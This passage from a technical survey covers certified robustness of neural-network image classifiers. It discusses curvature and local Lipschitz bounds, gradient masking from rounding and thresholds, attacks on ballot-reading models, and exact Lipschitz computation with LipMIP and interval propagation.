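| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

The measured values are only lower bounds on the true β, which could be higher at points between the test images. Even so, a gap that grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of almost 4,000 probably comes mostly from looseness in the proof.

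The bound is loose partly because multiplying the norms of two matrices assumes that the first matrix's output points in the direction that the second stretches most, which is rarely true. The bound also uses each neuron's steepest slope in some terms and its greatest curvature in others, although a neuron can't have both at once. The slope of tanh, for example, is greatest at zero, where its curvature is zero. These errors multiply from layer to layer.

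The limits also cover the whole input space, although a certificate needs them only in the neighbourhood of the input. For an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network, recomputing them for that neighbourhood raised the average safe radius from 0.50 to 0.58. Singla and Feizi found that a straightforward extension of this local computation to deeper networks gave no significant improvement.

A loose curvature limit can make it impossible to certify a network that is in fact robust. Under a projected gradient attack with input changes of up to 0.5, a three-layer sigmoid network kept 85% accuracy after ordinary training and 96% after adversarial training. Its certified accuracy at the same radius was 0% in both cases.

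### Composing limits layer by layer

Entesari and colleagues derive the limit from a rule for combining two functions. Suppose h(x) = f(u(x)), where u is the part of the network computed so far and f is the next layer. For Euclidean distance,

β_h ≤ L_f β_u + β_f L_u²,

where the subscripts show which function each constant describes. The first term is the curvature already present in u, magnified by f. The second is the new curvature from f. It contains L_u twice, because u determines both how far the input to f moves and how strongly that movement affects the slope of h.

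Applying the rule repeatedly can make the curvature limit grow rapidly with depth. If every layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature constant c, the limit is 28c for three layers, 2,016c for six and 523,776c for ten. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the limits are only 3c, 6c and 10c. Entesari and colleagues therefore built some of their networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

For other networks, they slow the growth with a better bound on L_u. They split each activation function into a linear part and a smaller nonlinear remainder, then multiply the linear parts of successive layers before taking a norm. This keeps some of the cancellation that multiplying separate norms would lose. On a six-layer network for handwritten digits, the new curvature limits gave larger safe radii than Singla and Feizi's when both were used in the same certificate.

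The rule also applies to more kinds of network. It handles convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, without expanding them into huge matrices. It requires a Lipschitz gradient but not a second derivative, so it works with the ELU activation when α = 1. ELU equals z for positive z and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative z, so its slope jumps at zero for any other α.

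Entesari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their largest network had six fully connected layers and 4 million parameters. Training it with a curvature penalty gave 62.1% clean accuracy and 52.1% certified accuracy for Euclidean changes of up to 0.14. On the same architecture, a method based on Lipschitz constants gave 42.7% certified accuracy, and ordinary training gave 0%.

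The penalty did not reduce this network's clean accuracy, which was 61.9% after ordinary training. But it reduced the accuracy of a smaller convolutional network, with 0.7 million parameters, from 80.0% to 61.2%. This suggests that keeping curvature low can substantially reduce accuracy in architectures better suited to images. The 4-million-parameter network is the largest classifier tested in this section.

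On a six-layer network with 56.19% clean accuracy, the safe radii certified 47.16% of the test images at a radius of 0.14. The attack certificates from the previous section proved that another 6.45% were classified correctly but had a label change within that distance. Together, these results show, without running an attack, that the network's true accuracy under the worst changes of this size must be between 47.16% and 49.74%.

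### Adding the Hessian at the point

If the gradient at x improves on the steepest slope, the Hessian at x might improve on β. Entesari and Fazlyab developed this idea in a method called HITAB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds). It requires one more constant, ρ, the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, which they compute with a longer layer-by-layer rule. To the two upper bounds compared in the previous section, Lε and bε + βε²/2, the method adds a third:

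bε + λε²/2 + ρε³/6,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative.

The third bound is at least as tight as the second when ε ≤ 3(β − λ)/ρ. To bound a fall in the margin, one applies all three to −g. In the sigmoid example, where ρ is 1/8, each bound is the tightest at a different distance:

| Step ε | From steepest slope | From gradient and β | From gradient, Hessian and ρ | True largest fall |
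|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.72 |

The Hessian helps most close to x, so HITAB suits branch-and-bound, a search that splits a region into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on a tiny neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor drone, not on a classifier. The network had six inputs, two layers of 32 tanh neurons and three outputs. They bounded the positions and velocities that the drone could reach over one second.

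| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and curvature | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient and curvature | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 | 531 s |

HITAB needed far fewer branches at both tolerances, but at 0.001 it cut the running time by only 4%. Each of its branches took about 2.6 times as long as the simpler method's at the looser tolerance and 3.6 times as long at the tighter one, presumably because HITAB computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for every box. The experiments ran on CPUs, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect GPUs to speed them up.

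Images would be much harder. HITAB computes its constants for Euclidean distance, and a box that allows each of n inputs to change by ε has corners at a distance of ε√n from its center. In the bound for a box, the λ term therefore grows by a factor of n and the ρ term by a factor of n^1.5. These factors are 6 and about 15 for six inputs, but 3,072 and about 170,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

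The Hessian of such a network would also have more than nine million entries. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest iterative methods that find the largest eigenvalue without building the whole matrix. These methods approach the eigenvalue from below, so a certificate would need to allow for the remaining error.

### Random convolutional networks

One can sometimes prove, without computing β, that the gradient changes little near x. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) does this for convolutional networks with random weights and uses the result to prove fragility, as the lower side of the previous section's inequality does.

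Their networks have a single output, whose sign determines the class. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C:

1. The output at x is at most a in absolute value.
2. The Euclidean norm of the gradient at x is at least C.
3. Within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

If the output is positive, we can move a distance of 2a/C against the gradient at x. Along this path, the output decreases at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3, so it falls by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign must change. If the output is negative, moving the same distance along the gradient raises it by at least 4a/3, which also changes the sign.

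The third fact is the hardest to prove. The gradient could change a lot if a few neurons dominated the output, but in a random network the influence spreads over more neurons as the image grows. Daniely and Mehalel also prove that a random convolutional layer is unlikely to stretch any input by more than a constant factor. Together, these results show that the change in the gradient shrinks towards zero as the image grows, while the gradient itself stays above C.

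The theorem states that for any fixed input with entries no larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the class with probability at least 95%. An image with N entries, most well away from zero, has a length of about √N, so the required change is about 1/√N of the image's length. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the smallest possible change, since even a random linear classifier requires one of that order.

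The theorem requires a twice continuously differentiable activation function with σ(0) = 0 and bounded first and second derivatives. It also requires (σ′(r))² + (σ′(−r))² to stay above a positive constant for every r, so σ can't be flat at both r and −r. ReLU fails the first condition because of its kink, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it. Tanh fails the last condition because it flattens in both directions. Softplus qualifies once shifted down to pass through zero.

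The network must also have a fixed number of layers, and the number of channels (values stored at each image position) can't grow too much from one layer to the next. The proof relies on independent random weights, so it applies to untrained networks and leaves open whether training removes the fragility.

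## How kinks, thresholds and rounding break the approximation

Curvature limits require a gradient that changes gradually, and many classifiers do not have one. Three functions illustrate different ways a gradient can fail to meet this requirement. The function f(x) = 20·max(0, x − 0.05) is flat up to a kink at x = 0.05 and then rises with slope 20. The function h(x) is a hard threshold, equal to 0 below x = 0.05 and 1 from there on. The function p(x) = σ(1000(0.05 − x)) is a steep sigmoid that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 around x = 0.05. At x = 0 it is saturated, meaning that it is very close to its limit of 1.

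All three change by 1 within a distance of 0.1 from x = 0, and their gradients at x = 0 give no warning of it:

| Function | Size of gradient at x = 0 | True largest change, ε = 0.1 | Largest gradient within 0.1 | Bound from that gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2, valid |
| Hard threshold | 0 | 1 | 0, where it exists | 0, false |
| Saturated sigmoid | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on paper, 0 as computed | 1 | 250 | 25, valid |

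The function with a kink has no finite β, but it is still Lipschitz, with L = 20. The total change is still the sum of the slopes along the way, because a missing slope at a single point adds nothing. The bound of 2 is twice the true change because f is flat for half the distance. The kink affects the first-order prediction more than the bound. For an input just below the kink, the prediction's error is almost 20ε, so halving the step only halves it, whereas for a smooth function the error shrinks with the square of the step.

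At a hard threshold, adding up the slopes gives the wrong change in h. The slopes between x = 0 and x = 0.1 add up to 0, but h rises by 1 at a single point where it has no slope. No finite L exists, and measuring the gradient at more points does not help because the gradient is 0 everywhere it exists.

The saturated sigmoid is smooth, and its bound from L is valid but useless, as with the steep sigmoid in an earlier section. Rounding also makes its computed slope at 0 exactly zero. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so a computer stores p(0), which is 1 − 2 × 10⁻²², as 1. The usual formula for the size of the slope, 1000·p(1 − p), then gives 0.

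### Where the output jumps and where only the slope does

Kinks are common in image networks. ReLU has one at zero, and max pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small group, has one wherever the two largest values tie. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that a single gradient step that changed each pixel by 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units in a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs.

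Smoothing both functions when computing the gradient usually made attacks only about one percentage point more successful. The main exception was a 28-layer network that classifies photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy under a single-step attack of 4/255 fell from 49.7% to 39.7%. Attacks that take many small steps gained little because they recompute the gradient after every step, so fewer units switch between one gradient and the next.

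Other components make the output itself jump:

| Component | What it does | At a switching point | Gradient in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max pooling | Keeps positive values, or the largest in a group | Only the slope jumps | Often useful |
| Reduced colour depth | Rounds each pixel to one of a few levels | Output jumps | Zero |
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel with a row of 0s and 1s | Output jumps | Zero |
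| Binary or spiking activation | Outputs one of two values | Output jumps | Zero |
| Top-k selection | Keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0 | Output jumps | Nonzero, but blind to the jump |
| Decision-tree split | Compares one input with a cut-off | Output jumps | Zero |
| Cut-off on the final score | Turns the score into a label | Label jumps, score does not | Zero for the label, often useful for the score |

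Suppose a classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest of eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on. A pixel at 0.071 becomes 0 and a pixel at 0.072 becomes 0.143, so rounding magnifies a change of 0.001 to 0.143. It also removes some larger changes, such as one from 0.08 to 0.20, because both values become 0.143. Weng and colleagues note that rounding puts a staircase function into the network, and that automatic differentiation cannot compute the gradient.

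Thermometer encoding has the same kind of steps but represents each level as a list of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, the k-th entry is 1 if the pixel exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. Its inventors proposed it as a defence, but attackers got past it, as described in a later section.

Binary activations output 1 or −1 depending on the sign of their input, and a spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Both have jumps. Binary weights don't add any, because they are already fixed when an input arrives. Quantization stores a network's numbers in a few bits to save memory. Rounding the activations this way adds jumps, but rounding only the weights gives a slightly different function with no new jumps. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere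 and turns smooth decision boundaries into staircases, but this applies only when activations are rounded.

Unlike max pooling, top-k selection can jump at a tie. Suppose two neurons have values of 1.00 and 0.99, and a small change to the input reverses their order. Max pooling outputs about 1 either way. Top-k selection with k = 1 outputs (1, 0) before the change and (0, 1) after it. If the next layer has weights of 3 and −2, its output jumps from 3 to −2.

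*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses these jumps deliberately, replacing ReLU with top-k selection throughout a network. The network is linear as long as the same neurons win, but its linear pieces do not join at their edges as those of a ReLU network do. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide enough layers with random weights, even small changes to the input are very likely to change the set of winners. Their networks kept higher accuracy than ReLU networks under gradient-based attacks, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the jumps were designed to disable those attacks.

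Top-k selection also appears in networks that were not designed as defences. A sparse mixture-of-experts network sends each input only to the few subnetworks, called experts, with the highest routing scores. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the experts' weights vary smoothly while the selected set stays the same and may jump when it changes. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured such a jump in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, which chose 4 of 32 experts for each input. Near a routing boundary, a tiny change to the input caused a large change in the output. This input had an especially large jump, so the experiment shows that large jumps exist but not how common they are.

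Decision trees consist entirely of thresholds. Each split compares one input with a cut-off, and each leaf gives a constant answer. A random forest averages many trees, which makes the steps smaller and more numerous but leaves the gradient at zero between them. *Soft Learning* (2026) puts nearest-neighbour classifiers in the same group. Zero gradients do not guarantee robustness, even though they give gradient attacks nothing to follow. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that an attack without gradients fooled ordinary tree ensembles with changes too small for people to notice.

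A cut-off on the final score is the easiest threshold to deal with, because one can usually analyze the score instead of the label, unless the system reveals only its labels. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025), for example, describes how some ballot scanners measure the light each bubble reflects and compare the result with a threshold.

### How saturation produces exact zeros

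Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, if p is the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

∇ℓ(x) = −(1 − p)∇g(x), where 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^g(x)).

The loss gradient is therefore the margin gradient multiplied by the rival's probability, which shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. This probability is 0.000045 at a margin of 10 and 2 × 10⁻²² at a margin of 50. The margin gradient may be large in both cases.

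In exact arithmetic, this shrinkage would not stop the common projected gradient attack under ℓ∞, which uses only the sign of each derivative and so takes the same step for a derivative of 10⁻²² as for a derivative of 1. Rounding can stop it by turning the derivative into an exact zero, which has no sign. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and many processors round anything smaller to zero. The rival's probability reaches that level at a margin of about 87. If a program computes 1 − p by subtraction, the result is already zero at a margin of about 17, because p has rounded to 1.

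Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so every function it computes is either constant or changes in jumps. Strictly speaking, this means no useful classifier running on a computer is Lipschitz. The jumps are usually tiny, but they matter when the true gradient is even smaller.

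Researchers have repeatedly mistaken such zeros for robustness. Brendel and Bethge's *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a claim that highly saturated networks resist attack and attributed the apparent resistance to numerical limits on computing the gradient. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) found vanishing gradients in networks with binary weights and showed that rescaling the networks' signals, which left every prediction unchanged, made attacks more successful.

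Lee and Chandrakasan showed that ordinary training alone can make the loss gradient unreliable, because large weights inflate the margins and push the loss too close to zero. When they reran failed attacks with a different loss, which targeted the second most likely class, accuracy under a single-step attack of 4/255 fell from 19.8% to 3.4% in a 50-layer network for small photographs. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the projected gradient attack fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. In another CIFAR-10 network, penalizing large weights during training reduced the effect of the new loss on the single-step attack from 8.7 percentage points to 4.5.

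### Ballot-reading classifiers

Mahmood and colleagues ran into the same problem while testing whether an attacker could print ballots that fool a vote-counting machine. They trained classifiers to decide whether a 40 × 50 pixel image of a bubble was blank or marked. One training set contained only clearly blank or filled bubbles, and a larger one added artificial borderline marks. None of the models had any defence against attacks.

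They took 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model classified correctly and counted the images for which every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero. There were none for a linear classifier. A three-layer convolutional network trained on clear bubbles had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the blank ones. ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, had zero gradients for all 1,000 images when trained on clear bubbles, and for 179 when trained on the larger set.

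To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking marks. The first mark's scores were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8. The rival class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computation gave 0, so the probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, the same as the true label. Backpropagation starts from the difference between the probabilities and the label. That difference was zero, so every earlier layer received zeros. The second mark had a margin of 36.6 and a rival probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero.

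Mahmood and colleagues changed the loss. They started from one proposed by Croce and Hein, which divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores so that rescaling the scores has no effect. A two-class model has no third score, so they kept only the negative margin. Its gradient is −∇g(x), without the vanishing factor 1 − p. They did not test 64-bit numbers, which would raise the limit on the margin from about 87 to about 708.

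The table shows how much accuracy ResNet-20 kept under one of AutoAttack's projected gradient attacks with each loss:

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Negative margin | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
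| With borderline marks | Negative margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results cannot measure robustness. At ε = 255/255 the attacker can turn any image into any other, so no classifier can keep 100% accuracy against a competent attack. A larger ε also cannot make a model harder to fool, although it appears to in the third row. For the linear classifier, which had no zero gradients, both losses gave the same accuracy at every ε.

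Lee and Chandrakasan reported this failure in undefended classifiers five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to observe it. The rounding-error explanation also fits a broader analysis by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025). *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* traces the rounding error to the gap between the two highest scores. Its remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss but rescales the scores at each step so that this gap has a fixed size, chosen to make the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. For two classes, the best gap is about 1.28.

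### What a small gradient leaves open

A small gradient is not evidence for or against robustness. Of the two ResNet-20 models, the one with zero gradients on every image resisted the better attack up to 8/255, while the one with zero gradients on only 18% of images lost all its accuracy at 4/255. A gradient can be zero because the scores are nearly constant throughout the neighbourhood, because they are constant only up to a nearby kink or threshold, or because rounding has set it to zero.

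A gradient can also shrink together with the margin, which happens whenever the scores are scaled down. Finlay and Oberman give the example of softmax temperature, a number by which some classifiers divide their scores before applying softmax. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of the probabilities but also pushes the probabilities toward the same value.

A model has gradient masking when its gradients are uninformative even though small harmful changes to the input exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which used it for models without useful gradients, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. A model that is constant around an input also has a zero gradient there, but this isn't masking, because no small change alters the output. Whether a model masks its gradients therefore depends on ε. The ResNet-20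 trained on clear bubbles does so at ε = 64/255, where the better attack fools it half the time, but no one has shown that it does at 8/255.

Papernot and colleagues demonstrated masking by attacking digit classifiers with gradients from either the model itself or a separate substitute network, changing pixels by up to 0.3 in both cases. Against a model adversarially trained with changes of 0.15, attacks using the model's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time, while those using the substitute's succeeded 39% of the time, so harmful changes existed that the model's own gradients were poor at finding. Against a model trained with changes of 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against finite changes is more promising than defending against infinitesimal ones.

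Masking is often unintentional, and it can arise without any threshold. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Some of the defences used non-differentiable steps, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded.

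A masked gradient can also be large. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only on single-step attacks of 16/255. The network classified 71% of images correctly when they were clean, 88.5% under that single-step attack, and none under the projected gradient attack at half that size. In networks like this one, the loss rose steeply close to the image and then fell again, so a full step in the gradient's direction overshot the peak. Gomes also argues that masking is a matter of degree. One published defence kept 73.5% accuracy under the projected gradient attack but 39% under AutoAttack, so its gradients were misleading for many images but not all.

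Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking, including attacks that fail even when they can change the input without limit, as the ballot attacks did, and attacks that do better without gradients than with them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) checks a range of models for the second sign. It compares the projected gradient attack with one that estimates slopes from the model's outputs at nearby points, and flags one model, based on the Laplace kernel. The gradient attack was stronger on the others, and the paper takes this as confirmation that they have no masking. That conclusion is too strong, because both attacks can fail for the same reason. The slope estimates used points at most 0.001 apart. They would give zero for the threshold function h at x = 0, just as the gradient does, although the jump is only 0.05 away.

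## Bounding change over the whole neighbourhood without smoothness

A ReLU network has kinks but no jumps, so the largest gradient in the neighbourhood still bounds how much a score can change. To use this bound, we have to define the gradient at kinks and find the largest gradient among infinitely many inputs.

### Gradients at a kink

Clarke's generalized gradient extends the gradient to points that don't have one. At a point x, it is the set of all limits of gradients along sequences of points that approach x and where the function has a gradient, together with all weighted averages of those limits. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its generalized gradient at zero is the interval from 0 to 1. Where a function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary gradient. For a function with several outputs, the same construction gives a set of matrices called the generalized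 Jacobian.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the local Lipschitz constant of any Lipschitz function is the largest norm in this set over the neighbourhood:

L = sup ‖G‖, over every G in the generalized Jacobian at any point of the neighbourhood.

For a single output, ‖G‖ is the dual norm, as before. For several outputs, it is the most G can stretch a step of length one.

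The proof adds up slopes along a straight line, as in the smooth case. The line may run along a kink, though, and never pass through a point with a gradient, as the line x₁ = 0 does for max(0, x₁). But a Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point, and Jordan and Dimakis show that the slope along such a line is no steeper than the steepest slope at nearby points that have gradients. The weighted averages don't affect the result, because an average can't have a larger norm than the largest gradient in it.

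The theorem is stated for any open set, but its proof works only for convex sets, such as the neighbourhoods here, because it requires the line segment between any two points to stay inside the set. Without convexity, the bound can fail. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on another, with a gap between them, has zero gradient everywhere on both intervals, but its value still changes from one to the other.

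The function must also be Lipschitz, which excludes hard thresholds. The formula would wrongly give L = 0 for these, because the generalized gradient at a jump contains only 0.

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, so L is the largest gradient norm among the pieces that overlap the neighbourhood. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes checking them one by one impractical.

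### When automatic differentiation gets the derivative wrong

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule, which is guaranteed to work only when every step has a continuous derivative. Jordan and Dimakis give a one-line counterexample:

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The right-hand side equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1. The neural network library PyTorch sets ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, so at x = 0 it computes 2 − 0 + 0 = 2. Setting ReLU's derivative at zero to 1 would instead give 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If each ReLU may take any slope between 0 and 1, the chain rule can return anything from 0 to 2, although the generalized gradient contains only 1. Maximizing over these values would give twice the true Lipschitz constant.

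The error arises because both ReLUs have their kink at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis rule this out with a condition called general position. With d inputs, the kinks of one neuron must form a surface of dimension d − 1, the kinks of two neurons may meet only in dimension d − 2, and so on, so at most d neurons can have kinks at the same point. The counterexample violates this condition because it has one input and two kinks at zero. Changing the last term to ReLU(0.01 − x) separates the kinks. PyTorch then computes a derivative of 1 at x = 0, which is a correct value because the slope is 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

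For a network in general position, the chain rule can return exactly the elements of the generalized Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that the weights that violate general position have measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability 1. Networks with special structure may violate it. For example, if the first layer has no bias terms, all its kinks pass through the zero input, which violates the condition when the layer has more neurons than inputs.

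### Computing the constant exactly

The gradient of a ReLU network with one output is a product of weight matrices and on-off switches:

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ Λ₁ W₂ᵀ Λ₂ … W_kᵀ Λ_k c.

Each Λ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and c holds the output weights. In their method, LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis write the search for the largest gradient as a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

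Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its switch a must satisfy z ≤ ua and z ≥ l(1 − a). The first inequality forces a = 1 when z is positive, and the second forces a = 0 when z is negative. Both values are allowed at z = 0, as the generalized gradient requires.

Backpropagation also multiplies each switch by a number v between p and q. The product y = av is not linear, but four linear inequalities describe it exactly: pa ≤ y ≤ qa and v − q(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − p(1 − a). With a = 0 they force y = 0, and with a = 1 they force y = v.

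LipMIP computes the exact Lipschitz constant for ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ using an integer program that encodes both the network's forward and backward passes. Earlier integer programs for checking robustness encoded only the forward pass. Stopping LipMIP early still gives a valid upper bound. LipLP, a much faster variant, lets the program's on/off variables take fractional values and also gives an upper bound.

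Jordan and Dimakis compared several upper bounds with the exact Lipschitz constant on two kinds of small network. The first kind had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and classified handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. For these networks, they made the comparison over ℓ∞ neighbourhoods of radius 0.1. The second kind was trained on synthetic data with ten inputs, and there the comparison covered the whole unit cube.

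| Method | Time, digits | Excess over exact constant, digits | Excess, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | 39% | 362% |
| FastLip (interval propagation) | 0.002 s | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite program) | 21 s | 114% | 39% |
| Product of layer norms | under 0.001 s | 213% | 997% |

No low-compute method was best on both the small ℓ∞ neighbourhood and the whole cube. LipSDP bounds the global Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, which puts it at a disadvantage on the small neighbourhood. Interval propagation did well there, because few neurons can switch, but badly on the whole cube. A sampled estimate was 37% too low on the digits, so it could not have served as an upper bound.

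An exact method can also test common beliefs about training. On a synthetic dataset, penalizing the squared weights gave a larger Lipschitz constant than using no penalty, although people often expect this penalty to make a network less steep. Training on single-step adversarial examples lowered the constant more than any other method tried.

### Why even an approximation is hard

LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always even approximate the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ constant to within a factor of d^(1−c), for any positive c, where d is the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential.

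The proof turns the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no two joined by an edge, and finding the largest one is among the hardest problems to approximate. The network has one input per vertex, which two ReLUs clip to the range from −1 to 1. It also has one neuron per vertex, which turns on only when that vertex's input is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so two neighbouring vertices can't both have their neurons on.

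In a graph with vertices A, B and C and edges A–B and B–C, the largest independent set is A and C. Setting the inputs just inside (1, −1, 1) turns on the neurons for A and C. The construction divides each neuron's output by one plus its number of neighbours, so A's neuron contributes a gradient of (½, −½, 0) and C's contributes (0, −½, ½). The total is (½, −1, ½), whose absolute values add up to 2, the size of the independent set. Turning on B's neuron instead gives (−⅓, ⅓, −⅓), whose absolute values add up to 1.

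The same is true of any graph, because each active neuron adds exactly 1 to the gradient's norm and the contributions never cancel. An algorithm that approximated the largest gradient well would therefore approximate the largest independent set too. The theorem means that every fast bound will be very loose on some networks. However, it concerns networks built to be difficult, so a particular trained network may be much easier.

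### Bounds from intervals

Interval propagation takes the least computation of the methods that use information about the neighbourhood. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs before the activation function have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each range.

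These ranges show which neurons' outputs can change. A ReLU whose input stays below zero throughout the neighbourhood outputs 0 there and contributes nothing to the local Lipschitz constant. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) deletes these neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices, then multiplies the norms of the smaller matrices to get a local bound. Deleting rows or columns cannot increase a matrix's norm, so the local bound is never worse than the global one.

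They also clip ReLU at an upper threshold θ, so that it rises from 0 to θ and stays there. Clipping adds a second kink, but it creates a second flat region where the neuron's output can't change. Their example has three inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each hidden layer multiplies its three values by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and the output adds the results. The threshold θ is 1.

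The largest factor in each hidden layer is 3 and the norm of the output weights (1, 1, 1) is √3, so the global bound is 3 × 3 × √3 = 9√3, about 15.6. For inputs within 0.1 of (1, −1, 0), the ranges are:

| Neuron | Input range, layer 1 | Output, layer 1 | Input range, layer 2 | Output, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 (clipped) | 3 | 1 (clipped) |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
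| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third neuron's output can change in each layer, and all its weights are 1, so the local bound is 1, which is also the exact constant. With ordinary ReLUs, the first neurons would stay active and multiply changes in the first input by 9. The same method would then give a bound of 9√2 (about 12.7), while the exact constant would be √82 (about 9.1).

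The clipped ReLU has flat parts of the kind that made a single gradient misleading in the previous section. They are useful here because the intervals prove that the function stays flat across the whole neighbourhood.

Intervals can also handle hard thresholds. A threshold at 0.05 can't switch if its input stays between −0.01 and 0.01. If the input can range from −0.1 to 0.1, there is no finite Lipschitz constant, but the output still lies between 0 and 1. Passing this range on to later layers gives a valid bound on the final scores, though often a loose one.

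Huang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 photographs with Euclidean changes of up to 36/255, about 0.14. They compared different ways of training one network design, which has six convolutional and two fully connected layers. BCP, the strongest earlier method among their ReLU baselines, trains with a global Lipschitz bound.

| Training | Global bound | Average local bound | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
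|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 billion | 481 million | 87.7% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 80.7% | 70.8% | 0% |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| With the local bound | 7.89 | 6.68 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

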